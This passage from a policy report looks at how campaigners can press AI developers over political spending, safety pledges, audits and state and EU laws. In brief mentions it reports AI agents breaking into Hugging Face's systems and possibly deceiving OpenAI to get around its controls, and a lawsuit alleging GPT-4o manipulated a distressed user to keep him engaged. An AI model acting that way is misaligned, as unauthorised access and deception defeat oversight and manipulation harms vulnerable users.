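|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

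The win rates are weak evidence of influence, since many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. The group also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules.

The Bores race is the clearest case of political spending that conflicted with a stated position. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, which OpenAI now says it supported, but Brockman had given $25 million to the network that helped defeat Bores in June. OpenAI says it doesn't fund any super PAC itself, and nothing in the public record contradicts that. A demand that covered only the company's own money would therefore have missed Brockman's donation, the largest sum.

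OpenAI's staff got Greg Brockman, the company's president, to back away from a political donation that a narrower demand could not have stopped. Brockman and his wife had promised the super PAC Leading the Future $50 million in total, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. After the Bores race, employees objected strongly. Brockman eventually told them that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited the staff. The committee kept the first $25 million, and Brockman's statement isn't a promise, but anyone can check the committee's filings for a second payment.

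Although a campaign can't fairly forbid executives from making personal donations, it can ask the company to say publicly when a committee its leaders fund opposes a law the company supports. OpenAI could have done this in Bores's case before the primary, with little downside other than upsetting its president.

Anthropic's donations are consistent with its public positions, so it would meet a demand that its political activity match those positions while spending about $40 million on politics. Campaigners who think AI companies shouldn't finance elections at all need a separate demand.

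### What climate campaigners tried

Oil companies faced the same complaint years earlier for endorsing the Paris climate agreement while funding groups that fought climate laws. InfluenceMap, a London think tank, developed a way to score them. Its analysts collect a company's consultation responses, official statements, executives' speeches and other evidence. They compare each item with a benchmark, such as what climate scientists or governments say the Paris goals require, and score it from +2 (strong support) to −2 (outright opposition). They combine the scores into a grade from A+ to F and score the company's trade groups separately. They also measure how actively the company lobbies, to distinguish companies that say little from those that support some climate policies and oppose others.

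A cruder version, which can be applied to FLI's table, gives a company 1 point for supporting a safety bill or opposing pre-emption, −1 for the reverse and 0 for silence. Anthropic's own positions add up to 4, OpenAI's to −1, and Google's and Meta's to −2 each. Their trade groups add another −3 for Google and −2 for Meta. The separate totals matter because more than half of Google's opposition came through trade groups. But small scoring choices can change the results. If OpenAI's later claims to have supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act count in full, its score rises to 1. Pre-emption is also a doubtful item, because someone could sincerely want one strict national law. Without it, Anthropic scores 3, OpenAI 0, and Google and Meta −1 each.

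Investors used this kind of evidence to press companies. In 2020, a proposal that Chevron report on whether its lobbying fitted the Paris goals won 53 percent of the votes cast at its annual meeting. Similar proposals won more than 60 percent at ExxonMobil and Phillips 66 the next year. The votes were advisory, and Chevron published a report but stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group. Two European companies went further. Shell announced in 2019 that it would leave an American refiners' association over climate policy, and Total left the Petroleum Institute in 2021. Investors were fairly good at getting disclosure, but few companies gave up a membership.

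AI campaigners will find it harder to work through shareholders. Anthropic's founders can outvote all its other stockholders on most matters, Zuckerberg's extra votes protect him at Meta, and OpenAI hasn't listed its shares. Employees don't have the votes either, but they have leverage because companies compete hard to keep them, and at OpenAI they have already stopped a $25 million donation.

### Opposing a bad bill

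A company can want regulation and still oppose a particular bill. The bill may be badly drafted, require tests that don't work, or give the job to an agency that lacks the expertise. If campaigners treat all opposition as hypocrisy, they will punish companies for pointing out real mistakes, and legislators will get worse advice.

Four questions help separate an objection to a bill from an objection to regulation:

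1. Does the company name the clause it objects to?
2. Does it propose other wording that would still require the company to do something?
3. Does it drop its opposition if legislators accept the change?
4. If it says another government should act, does it back a specific bill there with comparable duties?

Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047 matched its stated safety positions well. It objected to particular provisions and helped shape the final version, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

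OpenAI's lobbying matches its stated safety positions poorly. In its letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that frontier models raise national security questions for the federal government, and warned that companies might leave California. Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to enforcement by the state's attorney general and a new state board. But it proposed no amendments, and its main argument applied to any state safety law, however well written. OpenAI said it supported federal bills that would have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, shared research resources and paid for AI education, but by its own description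 none of them required anything of OpenAI.

Campaigners should also read the original documents, not just summaries. FLI summarises OpenAI's opposition as a complaint about outside evaluations and incident reporting, but the letter mentions neither.

A company could pass the first three questions by proposing amendments that remove a bill's main requirements. Campaigners can guard against this by comparing the proposed wording with the company's own pledges. If it has promised yearly audits but asks legislators to make audits optional, the amendment contradicts its pledge rather than fixing bad drafting.

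The next chance to apply the test is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and let independent organisations review them. In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers in those areas. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November changing this to "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive, but had not yet released the full text.

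Every developer that says it wants national rules now has two versions to choose between. Lehane wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which sounds like support for the floor, but he wrote it before Trahan proposed one. Campaigners could ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for the same promise:

> Within 14 days of the release of the bill's full text, we will publish our position on its audit, incident-reporting and pre-emption clauses, along with every amendment we request. If a trade group we fund opposes a duty we have pledged to perform, we will publicly disagree within a week. If the group keeps opposing the duty for six months, we will stop funding it.

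Congressional staff would know if a company left out an amendment it had asked them for, and could say so. A company that supports the audits only if Congress also blocks stricter state laws may have honest reasons, but it would have to defend that bargain in public before the vote. For Google and Meta, the last two sentences would be the hardest to accept, because the companies could no longer leave CCIA to oppose a bill on their behalf while saying nothing themselves.

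## Moving from cheap commitments to costly constraints

A company that won't leave a trade group might still publish a list of the groups it pays. Campaigners who settle for the list usually hope it will help them win something bigger later. The case for starting small rests on four claims:

1. The campaign can win a small demand.
2. The win sets a precedent that campaigners can hold other companies to.
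3. The campaign learns how the company responds to pressure.
4. A company that has agreed once is easier to persuade the next time.

It also assumes that the campaign has time for a second round.

### What a small demand wins

The Midas Project chose Cognition as its first target partly because it expected to win. When the campaign launched, the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, drew on his background in animal advocacy, where groups began by persuading local restaurants to drop foie gras and worked up to McDonald's. But Cognition ignored the group's emails. Cognition published its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) that September, though nothing links it to the campaign. Such policies govern how customers use a product, whereas The Midas Project had asked how Cognition would test its product for danger.

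A demand that is easy to meet can still fail if the campaign has no leverage over the company. One reader of the launch post doubted that the public could influence a firm that sells to other businesses. Johnston replied that animal campaigns had done best with catering suppliers, because a single hospital or university can take a multi-million-dollar contract elsewhere. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a few large corporate customers asking to see the safety policy before they renew.

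The claim about precedents holds up better, though precedents spread slowly. Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy 14 months after OpenAI published its own, and by mid-2026 none of the other developers that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) compared had followed. A precedent can also make it harder to win more, since a company that has matched its rivals can point to that when anyone asks it to go further.

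Campaigners who make small demands learn mostly how a developer responds to small demands. A developer's willingness to post a policy is weak evidence of whether it would delay a launch. Meanwhile, the company learns how little it has to grant before the campaign ends.

### Whether one "yes" leads to another

The foot-in-the-door technique means making a small request first to win a larger one. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, 17 percent of Californian householders agreed to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawn. Among those who had agreed about two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign on the same subject, 76 percent said yes.

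Later studies found much smaller effects. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the research, and nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. A 1984 meta-analysis by James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon put the correlation below 0.2 even in favourable conditions. If about half of people would agree anyway, a correlation of 0.1 means the small request raises the agreement rate by roughly 10 percentage points.

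The "door-in-the-face" technique, which opens with a large request and then retreats to a smaller one, also has a modest effect. Thomas Feeley, Ashley Anker and Ariel Aloe pooled 35 years of experiments in 2012 and found that the technique had a correlation of about 0.13 with agreeing to the smaller request, but only about 0.05 with carrying it out, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That gap matters to campaigners because companies also agree to things and then don't do them.

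Starting small would backfire if it led to moral licensing, in which people who have just done something good feel freer to behave badly. Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had just done a good deed would behave worse than a random person who hadn't about 59 percent of the time. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott later corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and their estimates ran from −0.05 to 0.18. A more recent meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues found an effect of roughly 0.6 when other people had watched the good deed and less than 0.2 when they hadn't. Companies make their concessions in public, so the larger figure may be more relevant.

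All these results come from individuals, and there are good reasons to doubt they apply to firms. The usual explanation of foot-in-the-door is that people who help once start to see themselves as helpful. But in a company, a lawyer may approve the first request and the head of product may reject the second a year later. The researchers also asked for an hour of someone's time or a patch of lawn, and no participant had a competitor who would gain if they agreed. Door-in-the-face seems to work only when the same person makes both requests within a short time, so a company that has refused PauseAI has little reason to feel it owes AIWI anything.

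The few studies of companies deserve more weight here. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong (2013) followed 49 large American companies and found that those with better records of social responsibility later behaved less responsibly. In Westphal and Zajac's study of executive pay, companies that had adopted incentive plans were less likely to reform their boards afterwards. Neither study shows why. The executives may have felt they had done enough, or their critics may have stopped pressing them, which campaigners can help prevent.

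Animal welfare groups later made a costlier demand. McDonald's agreed in 2015 to stop buying eggs from caged hens for its American restaurants, and finished the change early in 2024. After many companies had made cage-free pledges, the groups asked food companies for the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat and requires more space, less painful slaughter and slower-growing breeds that cost more to feed. Many companies signed, but McDonald's announced its own policy in 2017, which left out the slower-growing breeds. The egg campaigns probably helped by giving the groups experienced staff and a credible threat, but McDonald's still refused the expensive part of the chicken demand, even though it had agreed to the egg demand and went on to meet it.

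### The Midas Project moves from asking to checking

The Midas Project never got a first concession from Cognition that it could build on. By 2025 it was grading companies on the promises they made in Seoul. It also pointed out xAI's missed deadline and co-published the dossier on OpenAI.

OpenAI reacted much more strongly than Cognition had. In autumn 2025, it served Johnston with a subpoena at his home as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. At least six other nonprofits critical of OpenAI also received subpoenas, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, suggested that the group had formed around Musk's lawsuit. Johnston answered that it had existed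 for 19 months and had never taken Musk's money. Insurance brokers then refused to cover the nonprofit, which he blamed on news of the subpoena. A group planning to move from making demands of a startup to making demands of a frontier developer should arrange lawyers and insurance first.

In September 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's frontier AI law at least three times that year. Since January the law had required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied,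 and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. But according to The Midas Project, that older document has no assessment for loss of control.

This is the best case for starting with documents. Publishing a framework placed little burden on OpenAI, but once a law required the company to follow it, a small nonprofit could compare the text with three releases and identify what was missing. The pressure came from legislators, though, not from a second, larger request by The Midas Project. The approach is also limited because, as Johnston himself pointed out, companies choose the rules they then have to follow.

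### How Stop the AI Race changed its demand

Stop the AI Race began by asking executives for a statement about a pause, which is much easier than pausing. Its demands then changed four times in 14 months.

| Date | Addressed to | Demand | People in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Say he would accept a conditional pause | None (the protest was in London) |
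| 21 March 2026 | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | State whether they would pause if every other major lab did | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Commit to doing so, with China included | About 400 |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco's mayor and supervisors, and AI company staff | Declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city; staff to leave their jobs | About two dozen |
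| 14 November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | Negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence | About 150 |

The first demand got an answer at Davos in January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause and he said "I think so". Stop The AI Race (2026) cited his answer when it took the question to the other chief executives in March. The protest may have prompted the journalist's question, but there's no evidence either way.

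Before the July march, Michaël Trazzi argued in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026) that executives who merely describe what they expect to do haven't committed to anything, so the group now needed commitments. The March event page had already used the word "commit", so the change was less sharp than it sounds. None of the companies had directly responded to the group by then, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

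By mid-September Dario Amodei and Sam Altman were calling for government intervention, and Washington had not responded. Trazzi gave this as his reason for turning to local authorities. San Francisco's government is close to the companies' headquarters, but developers can train models in data centres far from the city, so a local pause might mainly have moved some staff elsewhere. Africanews reported a call for resignations. These would have put more direct pressure on the companies, but would also have removed some of the people best placed to report a danger from inside.

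Stop the AI Race's demands grew, but the group didn't build each one on a concession from the same target. When chief executives offered words instead of commitments, it addressed someone else. This was reasonable if, as the executives themselves said, only governments can stop the race. But it also let the executives leave a question unanswered. The group could have gone to City Hall and also kept a public list of which chief executives had signed.

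Changing a demand can also lose supporters. The novelist Robin Sloan admired the precision of the July demand, and wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general. Others came because of rents, layoffs or data centres, so one precise demand had brought together people with quite different worries.

### What a year of campaigning costs

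Johnston noted in 2024 that AI campaigners have less time than animal advocates did. A rough calculation shows how much less. Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, then over a campaign of *m* months it grows by a factor of

2^(m/4)

If the length of tasks that AI models can manage doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Models that could manage two-hour tasks at the start of a one-year campaign could manage 16-hour tasks by the end. After three one-year campaigns in a row, say for a policy, then an audit, then an outside veto, the tasks would be 512 times as long as at the start. If doubling takes seven months, task length grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year.

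AIWI's campaign had run for about ten months by the cut-off for FLI's 2026 evidence. In that time, one more company published part of its policy. Assuming task length doubles every four months, it grew almost sixfold over the same period.

An eightfold rise in task length needn't mean an eightfold rise in danger, but it does mean that a test or safeguard a campaign wins this year may not suit next year's models. Waiting also affects what companies will concede. A more capable model earns more, so delaying its release costs more, but more capable models also cause incidents that frighten executives, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

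Suppose a campaign has a 10 percent chance of winning an outside veto if it asks now, and that a year's delay would make the veto worth 40 percent less. These figures are invented. Leaving aside the value of the small concession itself, starting small is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning the veto to more than

0.10 / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 17%

A first win might make substantive constraints easier to secure if it brought the campaign money or members, or led to hostile press coverage of the company. Research on the foot-in-the-door effect, where agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, has found only weak results, so it is a poor reason to count on a first win helping.

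Campaigners can save some time by putting both steps in the first demand, for example by asking for the whistleblowing policy by March and the first outcome figures by September. The company could still stop after March, but it couldn't say that nobody had asked for more.

### Small first, large first or both at once

Starting with small demands works best when the second step uses what the company built for the first. For example, a developer that has set up a reporting channel can then count the reports it receives. Small demands work less well as a route to a pause, because publishing more documents doesn't make a company better able to pause.

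Groups that open with the large demand don't lose a year on preliminaries, and no company can claim to have satisfied them with a policy document. Pause AI UK was still demanding a pause when it led hundreds of people through London in November 2026, nine months after its march past the companies' offices (Yeni Şafak, *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*). But these groups may have nothing to check for years, and supporters can tire of a campaign that never wins.

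Different groups can also press demands of different sizes at the same time. Johnston, for example, was a board member of PauseAI while his own group asked Cognition for a policy. By autumn 2026, AI company staff had asked Washington for tools to slow development. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". In October, a coalition that included nurses, climate groups and Stop the AI Race walked out to demand a freeze from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The lawmakers' demand probably worried companies most, because its signatories could write another law if the labs refused.

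Campaigners often hope that an extreme group will make a moderate one look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 with online experiments on animal rights and climate activism. Support for a moderate group rose when another group used radical tactics, such as property damage, but a radical agenda had much less effect. A peaceful march for a total halt has a radical agenda and moderate tactics, so it may not help AIWI much. The experiments also measured only public support, so they don't show whether companies would concede more.

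Even so, pressing demands in parallel looks like the best choice when time is short, because no one has to win the small demand before making the large one. The main danger is that a company will satisfy the group whose demand is easiest to meet and present the matter as closed. The groups can agree beforehand that none of them will call a partial concession a victory for the rest.

### Signs that a sequence has stalled

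A sequence of demands has probably stalled if the company keeps improving its first concession without starting on the next. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy grew from three pages to thirteen, but no developer had reached AIWI's Level 2 by mid-2026. Another bad sign is when a company delivers less than it promised. Altman offered evaluators access like an employee's, but the pilot that followed appeared much more restrictive, NPR reported.

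Campaigners should also look at their own behaviour. If they change the target after every refusal, or spend most of their time defending an old win, they may have stopped making progress on the original demand. Turnout is a less reliable sign of progress. The September march drew about two dozen people (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), but Trazzi had announced it only two days earlier, for a Thursday morning. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reported that the group held rallies in some 20 cities in November.

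A group can easily explain away each of these signs during a campaign, so it should choose a deadline before the campaign starts. Assuming task length doubles every four months, it nearly triples in six, so six months is a long time to wait for a second concession. If the company hasn't named a date for the next step by the deadline, the campaign can take the same demand to legislators.

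## Turning voluntary pledges into legal obligations

Campaigns take demands to legislators so that someone outside the company has the power to enforce them. Companies can sign official-looking promises that give nobody this power. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Nobody can take a company to court under the accord for failing to hire the auditor.

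Illinois has passed a law that requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. To judge how much legal force a pledge has, campaigners need to know who can sue, what the plaintiff would have to prove and what the company would lose.

### Suing over a false safety claim

American consumer-protection law already covers some safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Only the FTC can sue under the federal law. A first case often ends in an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order. State attorneys general have similar powers, and some states also let customers sue.

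A broken pledge isn't automatically deceptive. A company that sincerely promised in 2023 to pause and changed its mind in 2026 didn't lie in 2023. To prove deception, a plaintiff would have to show that the company never meant to pause, or that it kept advertising the pledge after dropping it. A statement about the past, such as "we ran every test in our framework before releasing this model", is easier to prove false. Campaigners can therefore ask companies to promise to run the tests and to sign a statement with each release that they did.

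The activist Marc Kasky used California's law this way in 1998, when he sued Nike for allegedly making false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the law on false advertising could apply to those statements, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. But in 2004 California's voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property. A campaign group would now probably need to find a customer who paid for a product because of a false safety claim.

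Plaintiffs can also use a company's assurances as evidence of what it knew. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o exploited a ChatGPT user's deteriorating mental state to keep him hooked. It cites Sam Altman's reply to a safety researcher's public criticism, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it", as a sign that OpenAI knew of the danger and didn't follow through. No court had tested these allegations when the complaint was filed.

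### California's SB 53

Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the company's internal use of its models, but the company decides what to promise on each.

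When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. The law excuses a false statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but this exception does not cover failing to follow the framework.

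The legislature's findings support the case for securing documents from developers first. The legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, but that not all developers reported enough. Legislators could therefore make an existing practice compulsory instead of inventing a new one.

SB 53 also settles some of the wording that Google and its critics disputed in 2025. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, and developers must publish the risk summaries by the time they deploy. Google would therefore have had to publish them by 25 March, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, if the law covered a model of that size. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so Google might have argued that an "experimental" release was exempt. That argument would have been hard to maintain once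 Google had offered the model to hundreds of millions of people.

The incident rules are narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most parts of the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face break-in might count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and if that deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. A campaign for incident reporting should ask for a definition that includes any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems.

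Only the state's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework. Staff whose job is to manage these risks can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report.

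The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues. METR is none of these, so the law wouldn't protect what Tomek Korbak told METR before OpenAI fired him. It could protect warnings he gave his managers, if he met its other conditions.

SB 53 also overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. That would probably have blocked the pause that Stop the AI Race asked San Francisco to enforce in September.

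### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely copies SB 53, but it requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A new state office can write further rules, and developers pay for its work.

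California's attorney general has no comparable power. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, legislators removed a clause that would have let the attorney general update the law's main definitions. Another state department can only recommend that the legislature change those definitions.

The EU's AI Act requires more. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test those models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't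 sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that they do.

The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce risk, so a developer can't comply simply by keeping a weak promise. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which could cost the developer much more than a fine.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
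|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, but August 2026 for fines |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | The same, with more detail | The same, plus an audit | Assess and reduce severe risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
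| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

The Illinois fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Audits that the law requires, and audits it only regulates

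Advocates wanted compulsory audits in California and New York, but both states dropped them from their final laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In Illinois, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. For example, the joint business group that Anthropic runs with Accenture would raise doubts about whether Accenture's AI business, Faculty, could audit Anthropic.

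The auditor gets whatever material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

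This is much stronger than the White House accord, but the auditor checks compliance with the law, which mostly means checking whether the company followed its own framework. A company with a poor framework could pass. The legislature also did not give auditors the power to stop a release.

California took a different approach with two laws that it completed on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organizations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the agency's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case, so companies have a modest reason to buy one.

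The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 they will have to join a public register before selling the audits the law covers, and they must avoid conflicts of interest. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. California will have rules for auditors but won't require frontier developers to use them, while Illinois will require audits a year before California's register is due. Campaigners in California could ask legislators to require frontier developers to be audited too.

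### How much the fines would hurt

A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $76,100 a minute:

$40 billion / 525,600 minutes ≈ $76,100

It would earn the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 in about 13 minutes.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, repeat violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
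| RAISE Act before the amendment, repeat violation | $30 million | 6.6 hours |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

New York cut its maximum fines by 90 percent when it amended the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original $30 million maximum would have been small for a company of this size. A developer that only just reached the $500 million revenue threshold would need more than 17 hours to earn $1 million in revenue, so fixed fines weigh most on the smallest companies that the laws cover.

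Suppose, for illustration, that a company thinks it has a 50 percent chance of paying the maximum fine if it breaks its framework. If it cared only about money, a $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than $500,000, while the EU's maximum fine would deter violations worth up to $600 million. Releasing a flagship model a week early could easily be worth more than $500,000.

The maximum penalty also depends on the number of violations, and the American laws don't spell out how to count them. In September The Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting the risk tiers it had promised in four categories for each of three releases. If the accusation is right, a court could count three violations or twelve, so the maximum would be $3 million or $12 million. A campaign for a new law should ask for a definition of a violation, such as each day that a model is on sale without the required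 report.

Companies also have reasons to avoid a lawsuit they would win or could easily afford to lose. The attorney general could demand internal documents and question staff under oath, and customers would hear about the lawsuit. Small fines may still influence a careful company's lawyers, but they are weak protection when a launch is worth billions.

### The first accusations under SB 53

SB 53 had been in force for about six weeks when The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it with GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the two disagreed about whether the model's "High" rating for hacking was enough to require extra safeguards, or whether the model also had to be able to work on its own for long periods.

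OpenAI said indirect tests had not shown that the model could work that independently, and that its internal safety group agreed. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks on its own. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before the release.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* complicates both arguments. OpenAI treated the model as "High" without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and could argue that a company shouldn't be penalized for caution. But OpenAI also wrote that the rating activated "the associated safeguards", so a court would still have to decide which safeguards those were and whether a note in a system card can settle what the framework means.

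OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, so if the attorney general does nothing, no court will interpret the framework.

The September accusation would make a better test case because anyone can see whether a release came with risk tiers. The February dispute depends on a contested sentence and on an ability that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure. In the September case, OpenAI would still rely on its older Preparedness Framework, so a court would have to decide which document the company had to follow.

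### Contracts with customers, investors and staff

A contract can make a promise binding without a new law. Large customers are probably best placed to get such terms, because they can refuse to sign or renew. A hospital group could require a developer to follow the developer's own published framework, send the group each audit report, and give a refund if it breaks either promise. Losing a customer that spends $5 million a year could cost the developer more than a California fine for one violation. But the customer can usually recover only its own losses, and it may say nothing about a breach if the product works well.

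Investors can negotiate similar terms before they invest. After a company lists its shares, stockholders can sue if a materially false statement misled them and cost them money. American courts often dismiss such suits when the statement was only vague optimism, such as "we take safety seriously". A specific statement about completed tests is easier to sue over, but a successful suit compensates investors for their losses and doesn't make the company run the missing test.

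Employees could ask for a contract term that bars the company from firing them for reporting a breach of the safety framework to a named outside evaluator. This would fill a gap in SB 53. Staff with rare skills have the most bargaining power and could ask that the term cover everyone.

### Whether enforceable promises become vaguer

A law that penalises companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because a company can change its plan as needed. OpenAI's defence in February also shows why a lawyer might prefer ambiguous wording.

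Companies may say less when their claims carry legal risk, as happened in Canada. In June 2024 its parliament required businesses to have proper evidence for environmental claims, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, responded by removing the content of its website, and blamed uncertainty about the new law. In AI, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the AI Act.

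But the frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 were already vague before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be the original cause of the vagueness. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after the law took effect. The timing looks suspicious, but the reasons Anthropic published concerned its rivals, uncertain tests and politics in Washington. OpenAI strengthened its framework in at least one respect. In the May 2026 version, it promised a risk tier for loss of control, which its older document didn't assess, according to The Midas Project.

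There is too little evidence to say how large the effect is. Scoring the 2025 frameworks and their successors on the same criteria would help measure it, especially if the scoring separated subjects the law requires companies to address from promises they added voluntarily. The voluntary promises are probably the most vulnerable, because a company can delete them and still comply with the law.

If a company deletes a promise it never meant to keep, the public loses only a false reassurance. Deleting a promise does harm if the company would have kept it, or if staff could have used it in an argument with management.

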